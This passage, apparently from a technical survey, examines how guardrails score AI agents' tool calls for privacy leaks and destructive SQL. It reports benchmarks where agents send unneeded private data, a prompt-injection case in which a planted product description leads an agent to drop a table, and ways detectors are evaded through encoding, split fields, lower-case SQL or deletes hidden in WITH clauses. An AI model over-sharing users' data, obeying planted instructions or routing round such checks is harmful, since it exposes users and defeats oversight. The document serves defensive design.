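GLiNER2 also raised false alarms in the detailed results. For card numbers in the traces of one model, Qwen3, it had a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.61, which implies a precision of 44%. Only 44 of the 100 traces contained the card number, so GLiNER2 must have flagged all 100. Some of the other 56 may have contained an altered number, which Ahrend and colleagues did not count as a leak. Even so, a scorer that flagged every call mentioning a card would not help a reviewer choose between them.

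A language-model judge classifies whether text contains personal data. The stronger judge, Claude Opus, did much better on average but was erratic. On DeepSeek-R1's traces, it found every job title but none of the 50 Social Security numbers. The prompt for both judges named the type of data to look for. With an unfamiliar tool call, that type isn't known in advance, so a scorer would have to check for every type at once.

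Using a judge creates its own privacy risk. If another company hosts the judge, the scorer sends personal data outside the organisation to check for it. Ahrend and colleagues' early judges also tended to repeat their instructions and write long answers, which could have leaked the data again. The final prompt forbids quoting and allows only a short answer in a fixed format.

These results may not carry over to tool calls. In a reasoning trace, a model often introduces a number with words such as "the phone number is", which help an entity model or a judge identify it. An argument field may hold only the number, but if the detector also receives the field's name and type, they may identify the number more reliably than any sentence.

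### Data with no format to match

Card numbers are easy to recognise because they follow a standard format, but facts about people's lives have no such format, and almost any text can imply them. Li and Xu give the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The agent sends the weather service the cancer centre's full name and address. A pattern can match the postcode, and an entity model can label the name as an organisation, but neither links the organisation to a diagnosis. That requires knowing what the hospital treats and guessing that the user is a patient there rather than, say, a nurse.

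The hospital's name also falls outside the usual definition of what a detector should find. Microsoft defines an entity in Presidio as text that can directly identify an individual. Millions of people could have typed the hospital's name, so it doesn't identify anyone on its own, but combined with the user's account it reveals something few people would want to share with a weather service.

ToolMinimize tries to catch implicit personal data by using lists to look up the names of sensitive facilities and draw inferences from professions, so that "bankruptcy attorney" counts as financial information. It also checks for revealing combinations of fields. For example, a calendar entry titled "Appointment" is harmless unless its `location` field names a fertility clinic. This stage added only four detections to the 460 from earlier stages. The count doesn't show whether few of the calls contained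 such clues or the lists missed most of them.

A list of facilities can cover the famous hospitals, but it will miss most small clinics and individual doctors. Adding entries also causes more false alarms, because agents working for a hospital's suppliers, staff and neighbours may send its name for ordinary reasons. A language-model judge has much broader knowledge and can take the user's request into account, so it is the most plausible detector for implicit data. But the recall figures from *Safer Reasoning Traces* don't show how well it would detect such data, because Ahrend and colleagues counted only exact repetitions of the inserted data.

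### Language, encoding and split values

The e-mail pattern works on messages in most languages, but many other detectors depend on a language or a country. An entity model needs training data in the language it reads, and context words need translating. deepset's version of Presidio assumes English unless the developer chooses another language, and for languages outside its built-in list the developer must also supply a model. Identity number formats vary by country, and ToolMinimize's classifier covers only American ones. A detector without the right pattern or model usually finds nothing, so its result is the same as for a call without personal data. Ahrend and colleagues tested only English text, so recall for an agent that writes in Turkish or processes Brazilian tax numbers could be far below the published figures.

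Encoding has a similar effect. It changes the characters of a value but preserves the information, so a pattern written for the original characters no longer matches. Ordinary software often encodes data, for instance when it puts an address into a web link or attaches a file to a message, and an attacker can do the same on purpose. A scorer can decode common formats before matching, and ToolMinimize does this for one of them. Li and Xu tried ten ways of disguising private data, and the classifier detected nine. They don't report how often each disguise would succeed across many values, so this result doesn't establish a recall of 90%. If a scorer can't decode a value, it could hold the call for review, but it would also hold calls that contain images or compressed files.

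ToolMinimize missed one disguise, which was splitting a value across several fields. Ordinary forms may also split values, with separate fields for a first name and a surname, or four boxes for a card number. AEGIS matches each extracted string separately, and four digits are too short for its card pattern. A scorer could join neighbouring fields and search the combined text, but this would create new false matches. For example, an eight-digit date followed by a six-digit order number makes 14 digits, which fits the AEGIS card pattern, and one in ten such runs would also pass the Luhn test.

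## Judging whether a disclosure is necessary

A tool call that messages the payroll office may need to include an employee's bank account number so that the employee gets paid, but a weather query has no use for it. A scorer that treats both calls the same will either block the payroll message or let the number reach the weather service. To distinguish them, the scorer has to judge whether the recipient needs that value for the task.

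### Recipient, operator, field and task

If Dana runs the clinic's front desk and the user asked the agent to inform her, she needs Maria's name and the new day in the e-mail about Maria's appointment. She probably doesn't need Maria's e-mail address, which the agent also included. The company that operates the mail tool receives the whole message too, although the user is writing only to Dana. For a weather query, the tool's operator is the only recipient.

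Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, put such judgements in a table. They built 2,150 test cases in areas such as healthcare, tax and recruiting, and marked each private fact as allowed or forbidden for each tool. These are some of the entries for a visit to a clinic:

| Fact | Registration | Payment | Prescription | Notification | Handoff to another team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
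| Name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phone number | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Symptom | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Insurance type | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Last digits of card | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Every fact in the table is allowed for at least one tool and forbidden for at least one other, so no single list of sensitive fields could reproduce it.

People can make these judgements fairly consistently. Two annotators independently relabelled 21,994 pairs of facts and tools and agreed on 93.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86. The annotators had a written purpose for each tool, which a scorer may lack. They also had rules for some hard cases, such as limiting general tickets and handoffs to status, priority, routing and next steps.

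### Two definitions

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, define over-exposed data with sets:

over-exposed = (transmitted \ (necessary ∪ intended)) ∩ retrieved

Over-exposed data is data that the agent retrieved and sent on even though the recipient didn't need it and the user didn't ask to send it. For example, a user asks an agent to e-mail the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The file tool returns the whole transaction record, including the card number and security code, and the agent sends all of it. The card number and security code are over-exposed because the auditor didn't need them and the user didn't ask to send them.

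The last term of the formula limits the definition to data that a tool returned. If a user mentions a cancer hospital in a question about the weather and the agent passes the name on, the disclosure doesn't count because the name came from the user. The definition suits agents that copy from files and mailboxes better than agents that pass on what users tell them.

*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) defines minimum-necessary disclosure as releasing a value only when both the current task and the receiving tool justify it. This definition and Lin and colleagues' can give different results when a user asks for something unwise. If the user tells the agent to send the auditor the full card number, the disclosure counts as intended under Lin and colleagues' definition, but Fu and Fu's system would withhold the number if the auditor were not allowed to receive card numbers.

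### How often agents send too much

Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal information, such as asking a manager for a day off. Each model handled the requests once with an ordinary system prompt and once with instructions and examples for minimising private data. The table gives the share of tool calls with at least one unnecessary private item.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Privacy instructions |
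|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

All three models told the manager about the user's anxiety and panic attacks. They also put the words "Couples Counseling" and the therapist's full name in the title of a calendar entry. In another of Li and Xu's examples, which is less clear, one model sent a user's Social Security number and income to an accountant, who would need both to prepare a tax return.

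The three models date from 2024, and Li and Xu chose requests in which over-sharing was easy. Each request involved one or two tools, so each percentage is based on a few dozen calls at most. The rates therefore don't show how often a current agent over-shares in ordinary use.

Newer models still send too much. Hu and colleagues tested nine agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On the 1,150 cases that the team wrote from scratch, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the task, but they sent a forbidden fact in 17–29% of the instances where a call made this possible. The aggregate rate was 51% for tickets and 35% for handoffs. In one case, GPT-5.5 mostly sent the right facts to the early tools for a clinic visit, then copied the patient's name, phone number, symptom and payment details into a summary for another team. The agents never received the table of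 allowed facts, so some violations may reflect a stricter standard than the one they would have inferred.

Most disclosures of forbidden facts were in free-text fields. More than 80% of the non-empty `message`, `description` and `work_notes` fields contained at least one such fact. Free-text fields are common. Fu and Fu cite a count in which 36.9% of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's custom GPTs had at least one loosely constrained text field.

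Lin and colleagues' AgentRaft tests agents for over-exposure before release. It identifies which of an agent's tools can pass data to which others, writes requests that should lead the agent through each chain of tools, and tracks which data reaches the last tool. They built four agents on GPT-5.1 with tools modelled on real ones, and tested 608 chains with about five requests each. Over-exposure occurred in 347 chains (57%) and in 1,158 of 3,035 requests (38%).

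The leaks were concentrated in certain chains, where about two-thirds of requests caused one. If every request had the same 38% risk, about 91% of chains would have leaked at least once in five tries. Because the leaks were concentrated, a developer who tests an agent this way could find the worst combinations of tools and change them, for instance by splitting a tool that returns whole records into several that return single fields. The paper's summary also puts the share of transmitted fields that were over-exposed at 65%, but that figure covers only requests that caused a leak, so it overstates the overall share.

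Instructions may work better on newer models than they did in Li and Xu's study. In Fu and Fu's tests of four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, a privacy instruction cut the average rate of unauthorised release from 80% to 4%. It also cut task success from 97% to 72%, because the models withheld values that the tools needed.

A model's judgement can also depend heavily on how the prompt describes the recipient. In an example from *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), a model had a patient's record, a data policy and a request to see the record. It refused to reveal any of nine personal fields to a human, but revealed all nine when one sentence in the prompt changed the recipient to an AI agent. One example doesn't show how common this is, but it is a reason to check recipients outside the model.

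### The privacy cost of a call

Li and Xu's ToolMinimize turns the judgement into a number. It adds up a cost for each private item that its detector finds in a call:

privacy cost = Σ (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity depends on which of ten categories the item belongs to. The levels loosely follow the European Union's data protection regulation:

| Sensitivity | Categories |
|---|---|
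| 4 | Direct identifiers, health, finances |
| 3 | Quasi-identifiers such as age and occupation, location, relationships |
| 2 | Behaviour, patterns over time, intent |
| 1 | Implicit context |

Exposure depends on who runs the tool. It is 0.2 for software on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote service from the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company with a data-processing contract, and 1.0 for one without. The necessity factor is 1 if the tool does not need the item and 0 if it does, so only unnecessary items add to the risk score.

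In the earlier example of the weather near an oncologist, the agent sends this location to an outside service with no contract:

```
Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, 1275 York Ave, NY 10065

Hospital name (health)       4 × 1.0 × 1  =   4
Street address (location)    3 × 1.0 × 1  =   3
Postcode (location)          3 × 1.0 × 1  =   3
Total                                        10
```

The weather service needs only the city. After ToolMinimize changes the value to "New York, NY", the one remaining item is necessary and the cost is 0. If the weather program ran on the user's own device, the original call would have had a cost of 2.

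The exposure factor describes the tool's operator, so it does not distinguish between recipients. An e-mail about Maria gets the same score whether it goes to Dana or to a stranger, if the same company carries it. A scorer needs a separate check on the `to` field, such as the earlier rule that accepts only addresses at the clinic's domain. That rule can show that Dana works at the clinic, but not that her job involves Maria's appointments.

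Necessity is harder to determine. In the weather example, the tool's schema has an annotation stating that a city-level location is enough. Without annotations, ToolMinimize treats required fields as necessary and optional fields as unnecessary. A weather tool would normally require `location`, so under that rule the hospital's name would add nothing to the cost. None of the 25 public tool servers that Li and Xu tested had such annotations, so for most existing tools the cost mainly measures private data in optional fields. The tools' developers would also have to write the annotations, and some of them may profit from receiving more data than they need. ToolMinimize treats a schema as suspicious if it marks every field as necessary.

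Adding up the item scores has drawbacks too. A name and a diagnosis score 8 in total whether they appear in the same call or in two separate ones, although they reveal much more together. Five minor details about somebody's habits, at 2 each, score as much as the hospital with its full address.

Li and Xu changed the weights in 110 ways, and ToolMinimize always had the lowest cost among the methods that kept the calls valid. This supports using the cost to compare methods, but a risk scorer has to compare individual calls, and the evidence for that use is weak. When three language models rated the harm of 73 calls, their ratings had a correlation of −0.26 with the cost. The correlation was 0.04 after GPT-4o judged the necessity of each item separately. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, so even a good measure would have been unlikely to correlate strongly with them. Still, the test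 provides no evidence that a call with a cost of 10 is more harmful than one with a cost of 5.

### Rewriting the arguments

ToolMinimize can then change the call in four ways:

| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes an optional field | A weather query loses a note about a cardiology appointment |
| Generalisation | Makes a value less precise | A street address becomes a city |
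| Substitution | Inserts an invented value in a valid format | A real address becomes user@example.com |
| Truncation | Shortens a value | A nine-digit postcode becomes five digits |

ToolMinimize has specific rules for common types of tool. It reduces weather locations to a city, replaces calendar titles with generic ones, removes facility names from map queries and marks e-mail fields for review. For other tools, which account for 62% of the benchmark's scenarios, it removes optional fields that contain private data and generalises free text that contains the most sensitive kinds. If rewriting fails, it blocks the call by default, but developers can have it ask the user or allow the original call instead.

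Each operation can produce a call that the tool accepts but that no longer does its job. Substitution is the clearest case. If a shop's tool needs an address to send a receipt to, an invented address satisfies the schema, but the customer never gets the receipt.

### What the live test measured

Li and Xu ran 90 scenarios on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, which together made 307 tool calls. ToolMinimize reduced the average privacy cost by 90.0%, 92.0% and 81.2% respectively, with what the paper calls 100% task validity.

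A call counts as valid in this test if it fits the tool's schema and still contains every field marked as necessary. The test doesn't check whether the user got what they asked for, so a map query without a destination could pass if the schema didn't mark the destination as necessary.

That error occurred in a smaller test, in which Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios against simulated tools with and without rewriting. The results were equivalent in 16 of them (80%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 94%). The other four were map queries from which ToolMinimize had removed a required address. On 50 scenarios in the style of another benchmark, the cost fell by 89.1%, but only 60% met even the weaker standard of validity. These two results are better guides than the 100% to how often rewriting would spoil a task.

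The cost reductions are also less certain than they appear, because the cost includes only items the detector finds. A name it misses still reaches the tool but adds nothing to the cost before or after rewriting.

### Judging what free text needs

The basic version of ToolMinimize misses unnecessary disclosures in messages. Because a mail tool requires a body, the method counts every private item in the body as necessary. For this reason, 18 of the 73 calls in the main part of the benchmark scored 0, including all the e-mails. One of these messages mentioned a recent job loss that had nothing to do with the task.

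An optional extension asks GPT-4o whether each item is essential to the user's task and deletes those that are not. On the 90 scenarios, it raised the average cost reduction from 71.1% to 90.9%, and the reduction reached 100% for all 14 e-mails and all seven other messages. The measured cost appears to rely on the same judgements, so a 100% reduction may not mean that every unnecessary item was removed. If GPT-4o wrongly called an item essential, the item would stay in the message and add nothing to the cost. The extension takes about 800 milliseconds per call, compared with under 2 for the basic version.

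Lin and colleagues tested how well language models judge necessity by comparing the models' judgments with hand-assigned labels. On 100 requests that had caused a leak, GPT-4.1 missed 23 of 169 over-exposed fields (14%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 94 necessary ones (34%). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Plus missed slightly fewer over-exposed fields but wrongly flagged more necessary ones. A majority vote of the three models reportedly missed only three over-exposed fields and wrongly flagged four necessary ones.

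Voting alone can't explain that improvement. The three judges raised 112 false alarms between them on 94 necessary fields, 18 more than if exactly one judge had been wrong about every field. Each field can add at most two to that excess, so at least two judges must have been wrong about at least nine fields. A majority vote would therefore have raised at least nine false alarms, more than twice the reported number. The committee may have had different instructions from the single judges, or one of the figures may be wrong. Until this is resolved, the results for single judges are the safer guide, and they suggest that one model's verdict isn't enough to justify deleting part of a user's message.

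### Releasing, asking and withholding

ArguShield, the system that Fu and Fu built, splits a call into its separate values and decides whether to keep, ask about or hide each one. It makes three checks:

- **Source:** whether the value comes from the user's current request, a stored profile, an earlier tool's output or retrieved content, or has no identifiable source.
- **Relevance:** whether the task requires the value, could merely benefit from it, or gives no reason to send it.
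- **Recipient:** whether this tool may receive this kind of value for this purpose.

ArguShield hides a value that has no reliable source, doesn't fit the task or is inappropriate for the recipient. It keeps a value only if all three checks support releasing it without asking the user. If a value would be useful but the user hasn't clearly authorised it, ArguShield removes it from the call and asks. For example, when an agent books a hotel, ArguShield can release the dates that the user typed, but it might ask about a phone number from the user's profile and hide a home address. Fixed rules turn the results of the checks into a decision, so a developer can trace each decision in the log.

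Fu and Fu tested four models on 120 synthetic tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Without protection, the agents silently released 84% of the values they should have withheld or confirmed on standard tasks, and 76% on high-risk ones. ArguShield reduced these rates to 9% and 6%. Task success remained at 97% if the user approved every request for confirmation, and was 93% if the user approved none.

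Removing the recipient check increased unauthorised releases the most, and removing the source check also increased them sharply. Removing the relevance check hardly affected unauthorised releases, but it made the system ask the user more questions.

The remaining leaks were mostly minor. ArguShield silently released 1–2% of the high-consequence values it should have held back, such as medical details and government identity numbers, compared with 42–55% of the low-consequence ones, such as preferences and scheduling details. Another breakdown in the paper gives only 5% for preferences and profile details, so the rate for low-consequence values is uncertain.

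ArguShield did less well on 123 tasks from AgentDAM, an existing benchmark for web agents. The share of tasks with at least one unauthorised release fell from 80% to 20%, and task success fell from 96.7% to 93.5%.

A deployed version might do worse for two reasons. The relevance check uses the task's success criteria, which come with the benchmark, but a real user provides only a request. ArguShield also releases or holds each value as a whole, and the body of an e-mail is a single value, so its rules cannot remove Maria's address from the message about her appointment and leave the rest.

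### Rewriting or blocking

Li and Xu's comparison of rewriting with blocking is unfair to blocking. On 60 scenarios, a blocking method called PrivacyChecker reduced the average privacy cost from 11.68 to 0.47, but only 3% of the scenarios could still be completed. ToolMinimize, which rewrites calls, reduced it to 0.59, and all the calls remained valid. However, Li and Xu's version of PrivacyChecker blocked every call that sent highly sensitive data to an outside tool, whether or not the tool needed it, and 97% of the scenarios contained such data. A blocker that used ToolMinimize's judgements of necessity would let more calls through.

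Mistakes are easier to notice when a scorer blocks an action than when it edits the arguments. If the scorer blocks a map query, the user gets no directions and can complain or try again. If it removes the destination's street number, the user may get directions to the wrong end of the road. Renaming a calendar entry "Appointment" hides the details from the calendar company, but the user may not remember which appointment it is. Unless the scorer reports the change to the agent, the agent may tell the user that it created the entry they asked for.

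A rewrite can also overrule the user's wishes. Someone who asks for a day off may want their manager to know about the panic attacks, because the reason makes approval more likely. ToolMinimize can accept a list of information the user has agreed to share, but Li and Xu's benchmark didn't use this option. Li and Xu acknowledge that the system decides on its own and that a vague value may itself suggest the user is hiding something. ToolMinimize also rewrote two of 20 calls that contained nothing to protect.

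Asking the user avoids silent changes but takes up their attention. ArguShield sent about 20% of values for confirmation, and unnecessary questions made up 39% of its remaining errors. Approving at most one value per task led to the same success rate as approving all of them, so many of the questions could probably be dropped. But Fu and Fu simulated the user's answers, and real users may misunderstand a question or approve without reading it.

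A scorer could also return the call to the agent, as Naik and colleagues' guardrails do, with a note that the weather service needs only a city. The agent would then revise the call itself, so it could correctly report what it sent.

Automatic rewriting is easiest to justify when the tool gives the same answer without the private detail, as a weather service does when given only the city. It is riskier when the call may depend on the detail. Maria's address looks unnecessary in the e-mail to Dana, but Dana may need it to send Maria a form before Friday, so the user should see the change before the message goes out.

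## Detecting destructive SQL

An agent with a database tool can delete years of records in one call. To catch such a call, a scorer has to predict what the database will do from the text in the `query` field. The SQL patterns in AEGIS instead match signs of SQL injection, an older problem that only partly overlaps with destructive operations.

### Injection and destruction

SQL injection occurs when an application puts a user's input into a query without proper validation, so the database can read part of the input as a command rather than as data (*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, 2026). For example, a shop's website may have a fixed query that looks up a customer by name, and a visitor may type SQL into the name box. The developer can trust the query they wrote, but the inserted text is hostile. Injection patterns match the traces that such text leaves.

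An agent that calls execute_sql writes the whole query, so there is no trusted query for an attacker to insert text into. If the agent sends `DROP TABLE orders`, the injection patterns in AEGIS miss it because it is a valid, complete statement. They miss a single DELETE for the same reason. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, AEGIS blocks a harmless SELECT followed by `DROP TABLE audit_log` and records the signal "Stacked query: DROP TABLE", meaning that a second statement was attached to the first. The same DROP sent alone would not be stacked, but it would still delete the audit log. Injection patterns also wrongly flag agents' ordinary queries, as AEGIS did with harmless OR conditions.

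The AEGIS test suite has the same focus. Eleven of its 48 attacks are SQL injections, and no category covers destructive statements as such. AEGIS's perfect score on the suite therefore gives little indication of how it would handle a plain DROP statement.

SQL injection and destructive SQL written by an agent need different remedies. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) notes that escaping, which marks special characters in the input so that the database treats them as data, is enough against SQL injection. In its example of an agent, somebody plants an instruction in a product description, and the agent reads it while summarising products and drops a database table. Escaping can't prevent this because the agent wrote the DROP statement itself. Injection patterns still suit tools that insert an argument into a fixed query, such as a find_customer tool with a `name` field, because a name shouldn't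 contain SQL. Every legitimate argument to execute_sql is SQL, so the scorer has to assess what the statement does.

### Five statements at three levels

A scorer can search a statement for keywords, parse it into a tree that shows its grammatical structure, or query the database to find how many rows it would affect. The table compares these methods on five statements. In these examples, `orders` has 48,000 rows, each with a unique positive `id`.

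| Statement | Keywords | Parse tree | Rows lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DROP TABLE orders` | Flag | Removes a whole table | 48,000 |
| `DELETE FROM orders` | Flag | Deletes without a condition | 48,000 |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 4127` | Flag | Deletes with a condition | 1 |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 0` | Flag | Deletes with a condition | 48,000 |
| `SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE title = 'DELETE key broken'` | Flag | Reads; the word is in a string | 0 |

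A keyword search flags all five statements, including a support agent's search for a ticket about a broken keyboard. A check of the parse tree doesn't flag that query, and it identifies the two statements that obviously affect the whole table. It can't distinguish the third statement from the fourth, because both have a WHERE clause, which limits a statement to certain rows. Determining that `id > 0` is true of every order requires checking the table's contents.

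A condition such as `1 = 1` is always true, so software can recognise it from the text alone. If the database's schema declares `id` unique, the third statement can delete at most one order, so a scorer with access to the schema doesn't need to count the matching rows.

A WHERE clause is weak evidence that a deletion is small. The PostgreSQL manual gives `DELETE FROM films WHERE kind <> 'Musical'` as an ordinary example. This statement deletes every film that isn't a musical, which in most collections is nearly all of them.

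### The read-only policy in AEGIS

The central part of the AEGIS policy against database writes is this JSON Schema:

```json
{"not": {"properties": {"query": {"pattern":
  "INSERT|UPDATE|DELETE|DROP|ALTER|CREATE|TRUNCATE"}}}}
```

The inner schema describes a call whose `query` contains one of the seven words, and `not` reverses it, so the policy rejects calls that fit the description. It has these effects on five calls:

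| Arguments | Contains a listed word? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `{"query": "DELETE FROM orders"}` | Yes | Rejected |
| `{"query": "delete from orders"}` | No | Accepted |
| `{"query": "SELECT CREATED_AT FROM ORDERS"}` | Yes | Rejected |
| `{"query": "SELECT id FROM orders"}` | No | Accepted |
| `{"sql": "SELECT id FROM orders"}` | No `query` field | Rejected |

The second call gets through because the pattern is case-sensitive and SQL keywords are not. Many programmers write SQL in lower case, and a model may do the same and bypass the policy by accident. The injection patterns also miss such a deletion, so AEGIS as printed would allow it. Yuan and colleagues may have simplified the policy for the paper, but anyone who copied the printed version would have this gap.

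The third call is harmless, but the policy rejects it because the unanchored pattern can match anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word, and "CREATED_AT" contains "CREATE". For the same reason, the policy would also reject a search for customers with the status "DELETED" or a query ending in FOR UPDATE, which locks the rows it reads but doesn't change them.

The last rejection occurs because JSON Schema ignores a rule when the field is missing, which also caused the gap in the clinic's rule for `to`. A call without `query` therefore satisfies the inner schema, and `not` turns this into a rejection. This error is at least safe, because a deletion can't get past the policy in a field named `sql`. But the policy would also reject every call to a harmless tool such as `list_tables`, which needs no query, and any e-mail that AEGIS had mistaken for a database call.

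If a developer tries to correct this by listing `query` as required inside the `not`, a call without that field no longer fits the inner schema, and the policy accepts it. The policy would then allow a deletion in a field called `sql`. It is safer to leave the schema as it is and exempt tools like list_tables by name.

The list of words is also incomplete. The system in *AgentNLQ* (2026), which answers questions by writing SQL, blocks the same seven types of statement plus MERGE and REPLACE. The AEGIS pattern would still catch most MERGE statements, because they normally include INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE. But it would miss REPLACE, which in the MySQL database deletes an existing row and inserts a new one with the same key. Adding REPLACE to the pattern would cause more false alarms, because many databases also have a harmless REPLACE function that substitutes text in a query's results.

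### What a parser adds

SQLGlot, an open-source parser written in Python, turns a statement into a tree whose nodes a program can search by type. In outline, two of the statements from the first table look like this:

```
Delete
  table   orders
  where   id = 4127

Select
  columns *
  table   tickets
  where   title = 'DELETE key broken'   (text)
```

A scorer can check whether the syntax tree contains a Delete node and whether that node has a condition. Capitalization doesn't affect the result, and a column named `CREATED_AT` is parsed as a column rather than mistaken for a `CREATE` command. The tree also includes the table's name, so the scorer can treat a temporary table the agent just created differently from `orders`.

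The same check applies to UPDATE statements, which can destroy data by overwriting it. `UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'` has no `WHERE` clause, so it replaces the status of every order. The number of rows stays the same, so staff may take longer to notice the damage than if the table were empty.

Parsing is fast enough to run on every call. In SQLGlot's own benchmarks, the plain Python version parses a short query in about 0.23 milliseconds and the compiled version in 0.08. One stress test with a large IN list took 408 milliseconds in plain Python. An agent that deletes thousands of orders by listing their numbers could produce such a query, so parsing needs a time limit, as ToolMinimize's classification does.

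### Why the first word is not enough

A simple scorer might look only at the first word of a statement and allow anything that starts with SELECT or WITH. WITH introduces a named sub-statement whose results the main statement can use, and people mostly use it to break long queries into readable parts. In PostgreSQL, however, the sub-statement can itself be an INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or MERGE:

```sql
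WITH old AS (
  DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2020-01-01'
  RETURNING *)
SELECT count(*) FROM old
```

The query deletes every order from before 2020, although its main statement is a SELECT that returns a single number. This is a normal way to delete rows and report how many there were. According to Crunchy Data's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)*, a copy of part of the PostgreSQL manual, a data-modifying statement inside a WITH clause always runs to completion, even if the main statement uses none of its output. The top node of this query's tree is a Select, so a scorer has to search the whole tree to find the deletion.

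Other statements run commands that don't appear in their text. EXECUTE runs a statement that the agent prepared earlier, and shows only its name and parameters. A SELECT can call a function, as in `SELECT archive_orders(2020)`, and the parse tree contains the function's name but not its code. PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories* divides functions into three classes, and functions in the VOLATILE class can do anything, including modify the database. The scorer could look up a function's class, but VOLATILE is the default, so it includes many harmless functions. The scorer would raise fewer false alarms if it instead used a list of functions known to be safe and held calls to any others.

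### Dialects and unparsed statements

Databases use somewhat different versions of SQL, so a scorer that parses for one database while the agent uses another may analyse a different statement from the one that runs. Modern SQL's *with* lists several differences for WITH alone. PostgreSQL, SQL Server and SQLite accept it before a statement that writes, PostgreSQL also allows writes inside it, and Oracle allows function declarations inside it. Punctuation also varies. In MySQL, # starts a comment, which the database ignores, but in PostgreSQL it is an operator and the text after it is part of the statement.

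SQLGlot supports more than 30 dialects, and its documentation advises developers to specify theirs whenever they know it. Otherwise, SQLGlot uses its own dialect, which is designed to accept all the others. Apache's SQL parser has a similar generic dialect, but it combines the syntax of the others only where they don't conflict. Neither parser can identify the target database from a # alone, so the scorer needs the tool's configuration as well as its arguments.

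SQLGlot is also lenient by design and accepts some queries that a real database would reject. This is mostly harmless for a scorer, because a rejected query changes nothing. A query that the database accepts but SQLGlot can't parse is more dangerous. SQLGlot puts SQL that it can't parse into a generic Command node with the original text, according to *CLAUDE.md*, a developer guide in Debian's copy of the SQLGlot source code. A scorer that searches the tree for Delete nodes will find none there and may rate the statement as safe. It should instead allow a query only if it recognises every statement in the tree as harmless, and hold the rest.

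### Estimating and counting rows

A scorer has to query the database to tell whether a statement would delete one order or all 48,000. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command returns the plan for a statement without running it, including an estimate of how many rows each step will handle. For `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 0`, the estimate should be close to 48,000, and dividing it by the number of rows in the table gives the share of orders at risk.

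Row estimates can be well off. In an example from PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN*, the database expected 50 rows with an `id` between 100 and 200 and found 99. An error of this size hardly matters when distinguishing one row from 48,000, but it would let a deletion of 99 rows past a rule that holds any deletion of more than 60. The estimates rely on statistics from random samples of each table. PostgreSQL normally updates these automatically, but they can be out of date just after a large change. If an agent imports 10,000 duplicate orders and then tries to delete them, the estimate may still reflect the table before the import.

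EXPLAIN doesn't accept DROP or TRUNCATE (which empties a table). The parse tree shows that both affect the whole table, so the scorer only needs to look up how many rows the table has.

Checking a statement with EXPLAIN can itself be risky. If the scorer puts EXPLAIN in front of the agent's text, and the text is `SELECT 1; DROP TABLE orders`, EXPLAIN applies only to the SELECT, and the database may execute the DROP. This is SQL injection, because the scorer has inserted untrusted text into its own query. The scorer should parse the text first and send only a single statement to the database. It can also run the check in a read-only transaction, which permits a plain EXPLAIN of a deletion but rejects a DROP added after it.

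For an exact figure, the scorer can turn the deletion into a count with the same condition:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE id > 0
```

Counting the matching rows doesn't change any data unless the condition calls a function that writes data. But the count may take minutes on a very large table, and other users can add or change orders between the count and the deletion. Both methods also miss cascading deletions. If a database is set up to delete a customer's orders along with the customer, the count for deleting one customer would be 1, however many orders were also deleted.

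The number of rows a statement deletes may not reflect how important the deletion is. Deleting two million expired login sessions is routine maintenance, while deleting one row from a table of administrators could lock a company out of its system. A row count is most useful when combined with the table's name and some record of which tables matter.

### Dry runs

The database can also carry out the statement and then undo it. PostgreSQL groups statements into transactions, and a ROLLBACK cancels everything since the transaction began:

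```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 0;
ROLLBACK;
```

After the second line, the database reports how many orders it deleted, and the third line restores them. PostgreSQL's documentation recommends the same method for EXPLAIN ANALYZE, a variant of EXPLAIN that executes the statement and reports actual row counts and times. Adding ANALYZE can therefore make a harmless command destructive. In *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, Johnston pointed out to PostgreSQL's developers that the changes often become permanent immediately unless the user prevents it.

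A dry run gives the most accurate answer, but it has drawbacks. The database has to perform the whole deletion, then repeat it if the scorer allows the call. EXPLAIN ANALYZE can take significantly longer than the statement alone because it measures each step. Other programs that need to change the same orders have to wait until the rollback. The scorer also needs permission to delete, so an error in the scorer could destroy data.

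A scorer could avoid running the statement twice by leaving the transaction open, checking the number of rows, and committing the change or rolling it back. This also removes the interval between the two runs, when other users could change the table. It works for automatic decisions, but not when a person has to review the call, because nobody else could change the affected orders during the review, and AEGIS waits up to five minutes for a reviewer. For such calls, the scorer should roll back first and run the statement again after approval.

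The row count the database reports may also be too low. Crunchy Data's copy of the manual includes a query that deletes all rows from one table inside WITH and all rows from another in the main statement, but the reported count covers only the second table. EXPLAIN ANALYZE is better for such queries because its plan includes the nested deletion.

A rollback doesn't undo everything. If the statement calls a function that sends a message to another system, the rollback can't recall it. PostgreSQL can roll back a DROP TABLE, but MySQL and Oracle commit it immediately, so a dry run on either would actually drop the table.

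### Read-only access

If an agent only needs to read, the database can enforce that limit without a scorer. The administrator creates an account, which PostgreSQL calls a role, that can read certain tables but not change them. The database then refuses any DELETE the agent sends through that account. Because the database checks the operation it is about to perform, the refusal doesn't depend on how the DELETE is spelled, whether it sits inside a WITH, or how well a separate parser reads the SQL.

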